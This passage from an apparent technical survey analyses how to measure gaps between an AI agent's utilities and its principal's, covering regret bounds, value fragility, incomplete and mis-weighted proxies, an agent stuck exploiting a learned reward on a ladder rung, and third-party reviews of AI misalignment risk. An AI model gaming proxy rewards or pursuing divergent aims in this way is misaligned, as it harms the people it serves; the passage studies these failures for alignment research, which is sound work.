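This verdict is fair if Y might not be able to reach outcome 100, or might not find it. The builder who wants to do as little work as possible unless the house is finished is a good choice when completion is certain. If the client's money may run out halfway, the same builder has a reason not to start. The verdict is also fair for a reward function that someone will use to train a system when nobody knows where training will start or stop, because moving from outcome 99 to almost any other outcome is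 an improvement by Y's standard and a loss by the principal's.

The verdict is too strict if outcome 100 is certain to be available and Y is certain to take it, because the worst-case switch will never happen and Y's ranking of the other outcomes affects nobody. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong and that a weaker one might allow more permissive measures. How strict the comparison should be also depends on its purpose. Skalse and Abate point out that when engineers infer a reward function from demonstrations in order to imitate someone, it doesn't have to match the person's true intentions as long as it helps the imitation. If they want to understand what the person wants, it should match as closely as possible.

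### Ranking samples of behaviour

STARC metrics, EPIC and DARD all require the principal's reward function, so Yu and colleagues consider distances of this kind particularly suitable when the data include the true rewards. When the data don't include them, people can often still say which of two results they prefer. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such judgements in their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run of a task. A person compares pairs of trajectories, or of lotteries over trajectories, and the coefficient measures how well a reward function reproduces those comparisons:

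coefficient = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + T_R)(P + Q + T_H)]

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. T_R is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and T_H is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score runs from −1 to 1. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant doesn't change the score, and neither does potential shaping if the trajectories in each pair start in the same way and the task never ends.

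In one example, a car earns 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A lottery with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably rather stay parked. The person and the reward function agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Changing the crash penalty to −100 would raise it to 1. But the new reward function would still rank a drive with a 5% risk of a crash above staying parked, and the person was never asked to compare those two. A coefficient of 1 guarantees agreement only on the pairs that the person compared.

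The coefficient also doesn't reflect how much is at stake in each pair. If the principal compares all pairs of the 101 outcomes, Agent X scores 0.96 and Agent Y scores −0.96. X disagrees with the principal on only a few pairs, but they all involve outcome 0, which is the outcome X picks. Comparisons between lotteries can reveal how strongly a person feels about an outcome, but only if the evaluator includes the right ones.

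Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose reward functions by asking 11 practitioners to compare pairs of them for a small grid world in which an agent has to find food and water. Participants could see a ranking of 12 trajectories, which the researchers had generated from the task's own performance measure as a stand-in for an expert's preferences. When participants saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time. When they also saw the coefficient, they did so 93% of the time and rated the work as less demanding. The comparison does not include the time an expert would need to produce the ranking.

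In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners had a harder task, choosing eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged pairs of video clips. All 11 practitioners could see the total reward their weights gave each clip, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on those six people's final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but its size is very uncertain because the groups were so small.

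Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average. The researchers therefore developed a smooth approximation of the coefficient that a computer can maximise directly to learn the reward function from the expert's comparisons. In three standard simulated tasks, this approach worked at least as well as the usual training method.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses the coefficient to evaluate reward functions for pandemic rules, insulin dosing and motorway traffic. In the paper's method, language models propose a reward function's features, and the system learns the weights from preferences between imagined trajectories. Given a realistic written description of one insulin-dosing objective, the method scored 0.85, compared with 0.27 for a language model that wrote the reward function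 directly. On one traffic objective, the method did worse than direct writing, scoring −0.03 compared with 0.27.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose not to train policies on the learned reward functions and compare the results. Training takes a lot of computation in these simulators, and with continuous states and runs of up to 5,760 steps, finding a truly optimal policy is intractable. They also argue that policy performance reflects only the highest-ranked behaviour that training finds, whereas the coefficient reflects the whole ranking. This argument depends on a large and varied set of trajectories. They used 500 from successive stages of training a policy on the true reward. A learned reward function could rank all 500 correctly and still give its highest reward to some behaviour that none of them contains, as Mirage did in the maze.

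## Whether a small utility gap guarantees a small loss

A small utility gap guarantees that the agent will do little harm if the gap is the largest difference between the two utility functions. But correlation, EPIC and most other measures of the gap are averages, and the average can be small even when the loss is total. Much of the dispute between people who compare utility functions and people who calculate regret is about how often this happens.

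### The 2ε bound

Suppose the principal's and the agent's utilities differ by at most ε on every outcome. The value of a policy is an average over outcomes, so J_H(π) and J_A(π) also differ by at most ε for every policy. Then

J_H(π_H) ≤ J_A(π_H) + ε

J_A(π_H) ≤ J_A(π_A)

J_A(π_A) ≤ J_H(π_A) + ε

The middle line holds because π_A is the agent's best policy. Together, the three lines give

J_H(π_H) − J_H(π_A) ≤ 2ε

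The loss can be as large as 2ε, where ε is the utility gap. Suppose one option is worth 0.6 to the principal and another 0.4, and the agent values both at 0.5. Then ε is 0.1, and the agent may pick the worse option, in which case the principal loses 0.2.

In a task with many steps, a difference of at most ε in each reward adds up to at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ), so regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, prove that no smaller bound holds for all tasks. The bound applies even to agents that can rewrite their own policies, provided they always choose what is best by their own utility function. Random errors don't reduce the loss much. In a task described by Tětek and colleagues, every reward is independently too high or too low by about ε, and the expected loss is ε/(2(1 − γ)), a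 quarter of the maximum.

How useful the bound is depends on how much policies differ in value to the principal. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, regret is at most 2. That is 2% of the range if policy values run from 0 to 100, but if they run only from 50 to 52, every policy satisfies the bound. For the can-collecting robot, where γ = 0.9 and the best and worst policies are about 5 apart, the bound is 20ε, so it is informative only if ε is below about 0.25. An evaluator can make ε smaller by choosing the best unit and zero point for the agent's utility function, since neither affects the agent's choices.

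A limit on the average gap is much weaker, because a single outcome can account for all of it. Agent X's average gap is only 0.01, but all of it comes from outcome 0, which X picks. With a million outcomes, the average gap can be one millionth even when one outcome has a gap of 1. For the same reason, the constant in STARC's guarantee can grow with the number of outcomes.

### The debate about fragile values

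AI safety researchers have argued about this problem under the name "value fragility". *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 2009 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The worry is that a powerful system optimising an almost correct description of human values will produce a result that is worthless by the original values.

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, doubts that every small error in an AI system's values would be ruinous. The usual illustrations involve a person who writes down what matters and leaves out something essential, such as consciousness or boredom. Grace compares this to describing a face and forgetting that it has nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on faces also gets them slightly wrong, but most of the faces it produces still look like faces, and Grace expects learned values to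 be close in a similar way. Grace also questions the assumption that an AI system takes over suddenly and keeps its values forever. If people can keep correcting AI systems, the outcome depends on whether they correct errors faster than the systems gain influence.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that nobody has defined the distance that is supposed to be small. Two goals that seem close to a person may be far apart in a neural network's internal representation. Wentworth added that value is fragile under many mathematically simple definitions of distance.

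Alex Turner thought that both sides had left out how the agent acts on its goal. Turner described fragility as how much worse the outcome gets, in a given situation, when someone's goal changes slightly. An agent that always takes its highest-scoring option could do far more damage than a quantilizer with the same flawed goal, which picks at random from a top fraction of its options. Two people can therefore agree on the size of an error and still disagree about fragility, because one expects a single very powerful optimiser and the other expects many limited systems that people can correct.

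Wentworth answered that one can still study the errors separately from any particular scenario. The question is then which errors leave the agent's best state close to the best for the principal, given some limit on the states that the agent can reach. As a toy model, Wentworth suggested looking at how sharply utility curves downwards around the principal's best state. For small moves away from it,

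loss ≈ ½(λ₁d₁² + λ₂d₂² + …)

where d₁ is the distance moved in the first direction and λ₁ is the curvature in that direction. If λ₁ = 10 and λ₂ = 0.01, moving one unit costs 5 in the first direction and 0.005 in the second. If the agent can move only in the second direction, and not very far, its errors hardly matter.

The limit on distance is essential because, without it, the same error does more damage in the flat direction. Suppose the agent's utility function has an extra slope of 0.1 per unit in both directions. The agent moves until the curvature offsets the slope, at a distance of 0.1/λ. In the first direction that is 0.01 units, and the principal loses 0.0005. In the second, flat direction it is 10 units, and the principal loses 0.5.

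Wentworth acknowledged that the model has many problems. One is that it describes only states near the principal's best state, whereas Agent X's favourite state is at the bottom of the principal's scale.

### Proxies that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed goals that omit something entirely, the kind of error that Grace found in the usual illustrations. In their model, the principal's utility increases with each of several attributes of the world, and limited resources force the agent to trade them off. The agent's proxy objective includes only some of these attributes.

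In the content recommendation example, utility is the sum of advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D), and the resource limit is A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. The maximum utility is 20, reached when each attribute is 5. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the service starts with A and B at 2 and C and D at about 6.8, for a utility of 17.6. An agent that maximises A + B first raises utility to 20, when all four attributes reach 5, and then lowers it to 14.1 as A and B rise to about 7.1 and C and D fall to zero.

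To explain the turning point, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of the resource it uses. In this example, an attribute at level s has sensitivity 1/(2s). At the start, sensitivity is 0.25 for A and B and 0.07 for C and D, so shifting resources to A and B helps the principal. Once A and B exceed 5, shifting more resources to them harms the principal.

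The final loss in this example is moderate because no attribute can go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute eventually takes utility below any chosen level, whatever algorithm the agent uses. First, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it must form a compact set, which loosely means that pushing any attribute far enough makes the world impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough.

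A case with two attributes shows the effect of the compactness condition. Suppose their sum cannot exceed zero and the agent maximises only the first. If utility is −e^(−s₁) − e^(−s₂), each further cut in the second attribute lowers utility more than the last. Utility is −2 when both attributes are zero and about −148 when they are 5 and −5. If utility is s₁ + s₂, the same trade leaves utility at zero, and the agent can continue forever without harming the principal.

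This is consistent with the 2ε bound. The proxy differs from the principal's utility function by everything the omitted attribute contributes. If that attribute can fall without limit, ε is infinite, even when the proxy omits only one attribute out of a hundred.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify conditions under which an incomplete proxy is safe. If the agent leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain measured by a suitable proxy is an equal gain for the principal. The principal's utility also rises if people regularly replace the proxy with one based on the most sensitive attributes, provided the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Combining both methods leads to the principal's best state. However, it is difficult for an agent to avoid affecting attributes that nobody has listed.

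### Means mistaken for ends

A proxy can also reward an instrumental goal, which a person wants only as a step towards something else, as if it were a terminal goal, which the person wants for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies reward functions with this error. For example, someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables or may only want to be healthy. If they only want to be healthy, an assistant that assumes they enjoy vegetables will keep serving vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream.

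Their main example has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, an instrumental goal with a reward of −1, and a terminal goal with a reward of M. The agent can stay or move. If it tries to move from the common state, it reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability p. It can stay there indefinitely, but moving on always leads to the terminal goal, and the agent then has to return to the common state.

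Let p = 0.1 and M = 2. An agent that always moves spends five-sixths of its time in the common state and a twelfth in each of the others. Its average reward per step is (2 − 1)/12, or about 0.083, which is the best possible. The worst possible average is −1, which an agent gets by staying at the instrumental goal.

Now suppose that the agent's reward for each state is the state's value to the person, which includes the rewards that the person expects to follow. Measured relative to the common state, the values are:

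| State | True reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 0.83 |
| Terminal goal | 2 | 1.92 |

With these values as rewards, always moving earns an average of 0.23 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 0.83. The agent therefore stays there, and the person gets −1 at every step. Normalised regret is 1, even though the person does think the instrumental goal is a good place to be.

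This mistake can arise from a standard way of learning rewards. People compare short clips of behaviour, and the method assumes they judge each clip by the rewards in it. In practice they may prefer a clip because it ends somewhere promising. Marklund and colleagues prove that in that case the learned reward function equals the value function plus a constant, given unlimited comparisons of single steps that connect all the states. They describe an agent trained on learned rewards in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes an alternative that assumes people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state, and learns both rewards and values from the comparisons.

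Rewarding progress would have been harmless if it had been done through potential shaping, because the agent would then have earned nothing more for staying at the instrumental goal.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a reward function only slightly contaminated by value can produce the worst outcome, if M is large enough and p is small enough. With p = 0.1 and M = 2, the agent stays at the instrumental goal only if value makes up more than about 64% of the mixture. With p = 0.001 and M = 1,000, about 0.2% is enough. The reward for the instrumental goal is then wrong by 2, which is small compared with a reward of 1,000. But because the agent can rarely reach the terminal goal, the person's average reward must lie between −1 and about +1. An error of 2 is as large as that whole range, so the 2ε bound still allows a total loss.

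### Proxies that pass a test

Cross and colleagues ask whether testing an agent's utility function before deployment could rule out catastrophe. Their agent begins with a probability for each state of the world and, as its power grows, shifts the probability towards the states it values most. A proxy is catastrophic if this process takes the principal's expected utility to its minimum, however the agent shifts the probability. It is η-catastrophic if expected utility ends up at η or below. They answer the question for three kinds of test:

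| World | What the test ensures | When a bad proxy can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| A finite number of states | The two parties assign different utilities to at most a fraction β of states | If no state is perfect, a catastrophic one can pass whenever even one state may differ |
| A continuous range of states | A difference larger than α has a probability below β | A catastrophic one can always pass, however small α and β are |
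| States described by attributes | The agent values every attribute that the principal values | An η-catastrophic one can pass if some efficient state is worth η or less to the principal |

In the finite case, utilities run from 0 to 1, and a perfect state has a utility of 1. The proof constructs a proxy that assigns 1 to the principal's worst state and leaves the other utilities unchanged. In a railway example, an agent controls two switches, and the four possible settings are worth 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0 to people, with the last causing a crash. A proxy that values the first three settings correctly but assigns 1 to the crash is catastrophic. Agent X has the same structure, except that it assigns 1.01 to the worst outcome because another outcome is already worth 1 to the principal. If utilities could not exceed 1, the proxy would also have to undervalue outcome 100, which would be a second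 error.

In the continuous case, a proxy can have very low error on test data and still lead to a total loss. The proxy matches the principal's utility function almost everywhere but has a narrow spike at the worst state. Suppose ten numbers between 0 and 1 describe a state, and the spike is 0.1 wide in each dimension. The spike then takes up one ten-billionth of the space, so the average gap is close to zero even though the gap at the spike is 1. An evaluator who tests a million random states has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the spike.

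The attribute framework responds to the objection that a proxy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can include every attribute and still be wrong about their relative importance. In an efficient state, no attribute can rise without another falling. In an example from Cross and colleagues, a restaurant agent that cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Weighting attributes wrongly can even be worse than omitting some. In the content recommendation example, an agent that cares about all four attributes but gives revenue 100 times the weight of each of the others brings total utility down to 10.3, compared with 14.1 for the agent that ignored two attributes.

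These proofs show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the function with a spike as "not particularly natural". Estimating the probability would require knowing which functions a training process tends to produce. Some evidence suggests that machine-learning models tend to learn simple functions, but what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe the functions.

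In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues instead ask how much information a proxy needs to contain about the true reward function for a highly capable agent to be safe. They prove a lower limit:

information ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome to reach. D measures how far the required performance exceeds what optimising an arbitrary objective would achieve. The factor 1/p appears because most outcomes turn out to be unreachable, so the proxy has to cover a long list of alternatives rather than one safe outcome.

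If the required performance is 0.5, the benchmark for an arbitrary objective is 0.01, and p is one in a million, then D is about 2.3 bits and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, which is only about 290 kilobytes. Whether the requirement is prohibitive therefore depends on the numbers. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

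The theorem assumes that the reward for one outcome reveals nothing about the reward for another. This rules out the generalisation from examples that makes Grace optimistic. A second theorem lets all outcomes in a known group share one reward, but rewards for different groups are still independent. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be enormous for the coding agent, though they leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to future work.

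### Large gaps that cost little

The opposite of fragility, a large utility gap with little loss, is also common. Agent Y causes no loss even though it agrees with the principal only on which outcome is best. But Y prefers outcome 100 to outcome 0 by only 0.01, so a slight change in its utilities would make it pick outcome 0.

The agent has to choose the principal's best option if it beats every other by more than 2ε, because any other choice would violate the bound. When the can-collecting robot starts with a high battery, the owner's best policy is worth 13.8, and the next best, which waits when the battery is low instead of recharging, is worth 11.8. With γ = 0.9, the agent will follow the owner's best policy as long as its average reward for each action is within about 0.098 of the owner's.

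Much larger errors can be harmless if they are in the right direction. The owner counts a rescue as −3. The table shows what happens if the agent uses a different value, which changes only the average reward for searching on a low battery.

| Agent's reward for a rescue | Error in the average reward | Most the bound allows | Owner's actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −300 | −148.5 | 2,970 | 0 |
| −1 | +1.0 | 20 | 0 |
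| −0.7 | +1.15 | 23 | 5.0 |
| 0 | +1.5 | 30 | 5.0 |

An agent that thinks a rescue is a hundred times worse than it is will never risk one, but the owner wouldn't either. Overestimating how bad an outcome is doesn't change the choice if the principal would avoid that outcome anyway, but underestimating it can.

Errors also cause little loss when many options are almost equally good for the principal, because it then matters less which of them the agent prefers. For example, in Cross and colleagues' finite model, if half of all states are perfect and the principal's utilities take at least three different values, a proxy can be catastrophic only if it is wrong about more than half of the states.

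### Limiting how hard the agent optimises

An average gap becomes more informative when the agent doesn't always take its favourite option. Suppose a quantilizer with Agent X's utilities picks at random from its ten favourite outcomes, which are outcome 0 and outcomes 92 to 100. The principal gets 0.864 on average, compared with 0 from X itself. The drawback is that a quantilizer with the principal's own utilities would get 0.955, while a maximizer with those utilities would get 1.

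*Best-of-Tails* includes a general version of this trade-off in its bound on regret for language models. The part of the bound that comes from errors in the reward model is

ε × √E[w²] / E[w]

where ε is the reward model's typical error on the original language model's responses and w is the weight that the policy gives each response, which rises with the estimated reward. If the policy picks at random from the top quarter of responses, the multiplier is 2. For the top 1% it is 10, and for the top 0.01% it is 100. On the 101 outcomes, Agent X's root-mean-square error is about 0.1 and always picking one outcome gives a multiplier of about 10. The product is 1.01, exactly the error at outcome 0.

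Whether stronger selection eventually does harm depends on how often extreme errors occur. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) treats a proxy as the sum of the true goal and an error, and considers only options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. If the goal and the error follow a bell curve, extreme errors are very rare. Suppose the two are independent and the goal's variance is four times the error's. Among options with a proxy score above 10, the goal then averages about 8, so choosing high scores works well. Yet the proxy's correlation with the goal is only about 0.22 among those options, compared with 0.89 among all options. A useful proxy can therefore look bad even when the correlation is measured among the best-scoring options.

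The result is very different if extreme errors are more common than extremely good outcomes, because a high proxy score is then mostly evidence of a large error. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's models, large errors also tend to occur where the goal is low. With typical settings, the goal averages 1 over all options but only about 0.0001 among those with a proxy score above 100.

Marklund and colleagues call the value of moderate optimisation "Goldilocks' Law". They prove that, however little information the designer can provide, optimising some proxy to some level will do better than acting with no information. The theorem requires only that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. It doesn't identify the right level, which an operator would have to find in practice. Developers of language models already apply such limits when they stop training early or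 keep a model close to its original version.

### Which differences matter

The derivation of the 2ε bound uses the agent's errors on only two policies, the principal's best and the agent's own choice. Written out in full,

regret = [J_H(π_H) − J_A(π_H)] + [J_A(π_A) − J_H(π_A)] − [J_A(π_A) − J_A(π_H)]

The first bracket is how much the agent undervalues the principal's best policy, and the second is how much it overvalues its own choice. The last bracket is how much the agent prefers its own choice to the principal's best policy, which is never negative. For Agent X, the equation gives 0 + 1.01 − 0.01 = 1. X's utilities for the other 99 outcomes don't appear in the equation.

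An error therefore threatens the principal when it makes some bad policy look better than the best one, and it can do this while adding almost nothing to the average gap. The spike, the omitted attribute and the overvalued instrumental goal all have this effect. The error must also be large compared with the differences between policies that the principal can actually obtain. It can look harmless when compared with the largest reward, as it did when the terminal goal was worth 1,000.

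An evaluator who can't predict the agent's choice needs a limit on the agent's errors across every policy it might choose. A small average gap can provide that limit only if the agent's policy stays close to the behaviour the evaluator averaged over.

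## Telling different aims apart from lack of skill, different beliefs and poor coordination

The 2ε bound assumes that the agent finds and follows the policy it likes best, and that the agent and principal agree on how likely each result is. Real agents make mistakes, hold beliefs their principals don't share and coordinate poorly with each other. Any of these problems can harm the principal as much as a difference in aims, but they need different remedies. More training will help an agent that has the right aims but lacks skill, but it may make a misaligned agent do more harm.

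### Lack of skill

Sourbut and colleagues require measures of alignment and capability to vary independently, so that any degree of one can occur with any degree of the other. They achieve this by defining alignment in terms of payoffs alone and capability in terms of how well an agent plays. For an agent that follows policy π,

capability = [J_A(π) − min J_A] / [max J_A − min J_A]

where the minimum and maximum cover everything the agent could have done, given what the others did. This is Kosoy's formula with the agent's utilities in place of the principal's. Sourbut and colleagues also considered counting the strategies available to an agent, but having fewer options can be an advantage, as when a player makes a commitment that forces an opponent to back down.

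On the 101 outcomes, a small loss of skill reverses the results for Agents X and Y. With a capability of 0.99 instead of 1, each picks its second-favourite outcome, which is 100 for X and 0 for Y. The principal's regret falls from 1 to 0 with X and rises from 0 to 1 with Y, although neither agent's aims have changed.

Regret alone doesn't show which problem an agent has. An agent with the principal's own utilities and a capability of 0.5 picks outcome 50. So does a fully capable agent that likes outcome 50 best. Regret is 0.5 in both cases, but only the agent with the principal's utilities would do better with more skill. An evaluator can separate the two causes by adding and subtracting the value of the agent's favourite policy:

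regret = [J_H(π_H) − J_H(π_A)] + [J_H(π_A) − J_H(π)]

The left bracket is the loss from different aims, and the right bracket is the loss from imperfect skill. For X with a capability of 0.99, these losses are 1 and −1, so the lack of skill cancels the harm from different aims. But this calculation requires π_A, and so usually the agent's utility function, which isn't needed for measuring regret alone.

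The main theorem in Sourbut and colleagues extends this idea to several principals, each with its own agent. It puts an upper limit on the difference between the best average utility the principals could have had and what they get. The limit is a sum of four terms, for misalignment between agents and principals, the agents' individual mistakes, their failure to cooperate, and differences in the relative scale of their utilities. With a single agent and the Euclidean norm, it reduces to

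regret ≤ 4m(1 − individual alignment) + r[max J_A − J_A(π)]

where m is the norm of the principal's utilities after subtracting their mean, and r converts the agent's units into the principal's. On the 101 outcomes, m is 2.93. For fully capable agents, the right-hand term is zero and the limit is about 2.0 for X and 11.5 for Y. The actual losses are 1 and 0, and no choice could cost the principal more than 1. The theorem guarantees that the loss disappears if all the causes do, but its terms don't show how much of an actual loss each cause produced.

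Sourbut and colleagues also ran simulations with four measures: individual alignment, individual capability, collective alignment (how similar the players' preferences are to each other) and collective capability (how well the agents work together). They varied one measure at a time, holding the other three at 0.9, and generated 25 random games of about ten outcomes at each step. The principals' average utility rose with all four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in such small games. The same relationships held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, although the theoretical limits became looser.

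Capability is difficult to estimate because it depends on results that the agent could have achieved but didn't. If an agent's skill never changes, an observer may never see those results. An observer who sees agents only in a group also learns little about how well each would do alone. Even with both kinds of observation and the assumption that no utility is negative, Sourbut and colleagues could derive only upper limits on capability.

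### A low risk because of limited capability

AI companies already have to separate these causes when they assess their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues separately that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably mitigate most catastrophic harm.

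METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an outside assessment of this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk had probably been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because alignment training or safeguards had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

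Jurkovic and colleagues thought the expected loss was small but didn't know how far the models' aims differed from their developers'. Such a conclusion holds only while capabilities stay limited. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. An evaluator who relies on low capability therefore needs to repeat the assessment often, with tests that are becoming less reliable.

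### Different beliefs

The principal and the agent may also disagree about the probabilities that determine a policy's value. Suppose an AI system has the same utility function as its user and can either carry out a plan or do nothing. The plan is worth +100 if it works and −100 if it fails, and doing nothing is worth 0. The system assigns the plan a 90% chance of working, which gives an expected value of +80. The user puts the chance at 20%, which gives −60. The utility gap is zero, but if the system goes ahead, regret is 60 by the user's probabilities and zero by the system's.

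Abram Demski's *Policy Alignment* (2018) argues that the system should not go ahead. Demski, an AI alignment researcher, contrasts two ways to build a helpful AI. A value-learning system learns the human's utility function and maximises it according to the system's own beliefs. A policy-aligned system picks the action a for which

E_H[U_H | the system does a when it has evidence e]

is highest, where E_H is an average using the human's probabilities. A value-learning system would use its own probabilities in the same formula.

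In one of Demski's examples, the system must decide immediately whether to carry out a plan like the one above, with no time to test who is right. The value-learning system carries out the plan and the policy-aligned one doesn't. Demski concedes that a value-learning system might have set up safeguards to avoid such a situation, since people want a say in big decisions about their future. But if it did arise, Demski thinks the policy-aligned system would do the right thing.

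A commenter objected that this wastes the system's superior knowledge, arguing that an AI system that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket even if its user doesn't know that it knows them and would rather it didn't buy one. Demski replied that this depends on how much the user trusts the system. The formula evaluates a rule for what to do with given evidence, such as "buy a ticket when you are confident of the numbers". If the user believes the system is well calibrated about lottery numbers, they will approve of this rule and the system will buy the ticket, but a user who believes it is often wrong has no reason to want it to. In the plan example, the user might think that 70% of the plans the system recommends this confidently will work. The user's expected value for following the recommendation is then 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = +40, so the policy-aligned system goes ahead.

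This answers the objection only if the user's trust is accurate. A user who trusts the system too little loses the benefit of good plans, and one who trusts it too much lets it carry out bad ones. The commenter would have been happy with a system that had the true utility function and true beliefs, even if it couldn't justify them to anyone. Demski thought people would reasonably conclude that such a system was overconfident and want to shut it down. The commenter also worried about a system that explains its plans in order to win approval, because if explanations change what the user believes, the system is aligned with something it can manipulate. Another participant suggested a compromise in which the system uses its own beliefs but asks for clarification when its choice differs too much from what the user would approve.

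Regret is especially hard to measure when the parties' beliefs differ, because someone has to decide whose probabilities to use. Comparing utility functions avoids that decision by ignoring beliefs, so it would give the system in the example a perfect score. Comparing how the parties rank policies would reveal the disagreement if each party used its own probabilities, but it would not show whether the disagreement came from beliefs or aims.

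### Delegating to a misaligned expert

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* considers when a principal should delegate decisions to an agent. The principal judges this by its own probabilities, which include its beliefs about what the agent knows. If the two share a utility function, the principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision if and only if it totally trusts the agent. Total trust means that whenever the principal learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, the principal also expects it to be at least t. If their utility functions may also differ, the condition is instead near-perfect agreement between their preferences.

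Much less agreement is enough for a limited set of decisions. Suppose the principal thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and may be offered, at some price, a bet that pays $1 if it rains. The agent's probability will be either 60% or 40%. The principal considers the agent far too cautious, and is sure that it will rain if the agent says 60% and stay dry if it says 40%. At a price of $0.45, the principal would make $0.05 on average by always betting, while the agent would bet only when it says 60% and make $0.275 on average. At every other price, delegating is at least as good as the principal deciding alone. The two would still disagree about some bets. At a price of $0.90, the agent would refuse even when it says 60%, but a principal who knew the agent had said 60% would accept.

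An expert's knowledge can also outweigh a difference in aims. In two of the paper's examples, a box contains an unknown payoff and someone must decide whether to open it. The expert first learns one value that is not in the box. In the low-stakes example, the possible values are −5, 3 and 8, and the expert gets either 4 more or 3 less than the principal from opening the box, with equal probability. In the high-stakes example, the values are −400, 25, 100 and 225, and the expert's utility is the square root of any gain or minus the square root of any loss. The table shows the principal's average payoff, with a perfectly aligned expert for comparison.

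| Example | Principal decides | Aligned expert decides | Misaligned expert decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | 2.00 | 2.33 | 1.92 |
| High stakes | 0 | 29.17 | 22.92 |

With low stakes, the principal should decide alone, because the gain from the expert's knowledge is 0.33 and the loss from misalignment is 0.42. With high stakes, the gain rises to 29.17 and the loss to only 6.25, so the principal should delegate.

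The paper adds a $50 fee to the high-stakes example and still recommends delegation, but the principal would then lose about $27 on average. Its scoring method counts avoided losses as gains, and it treats the fee as avoided whenever the expert leaves the box closed, even though the principal still has to pay it.

Agents also differ in reach, meaning the options and decision problems they have access to. In a third example, a principal and an agent with identical beliefs and utilities each decide whether to open boxes, but the agent has access to two additional boxes with good contents. If all accessible boxes are equally likely to come up, the average payoff is 0.67 for the principal and 1.90 for the agent. Greater reach can make even a hostile agent worth using. If a principal could reach only outcomes 0 to 40 of the 101, and an agent with exactly opposite preferences could reach only outcomes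 60 to 100, the principal would get 0.40 alone and 0.60 from the agent. But an agent with greater reach may also have access to much worse options than the principal.

Because knowledge and reach can both outweigh a difference in aims, a good expected result is weak evidence of shared aims.

### Poor coordination

Agents acting at once can each serve their own principal perfectly and still produce a result that is bad for everyone. Sourbut and colleagues prove this with a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each principal gets 0.99 if both agents cooperate and 0.01 if both defect. If only one agent defects, its principal gets 1 and the other gets 0. Two fully capable and perfectly aligned agents will both defect, because defecting is better for an agent's principal whatever the other agent does. Each principal then gets 0.98 less than if both agents had cooperated, yet each principal's regret is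 zero if the other agent's choice is held fixed.

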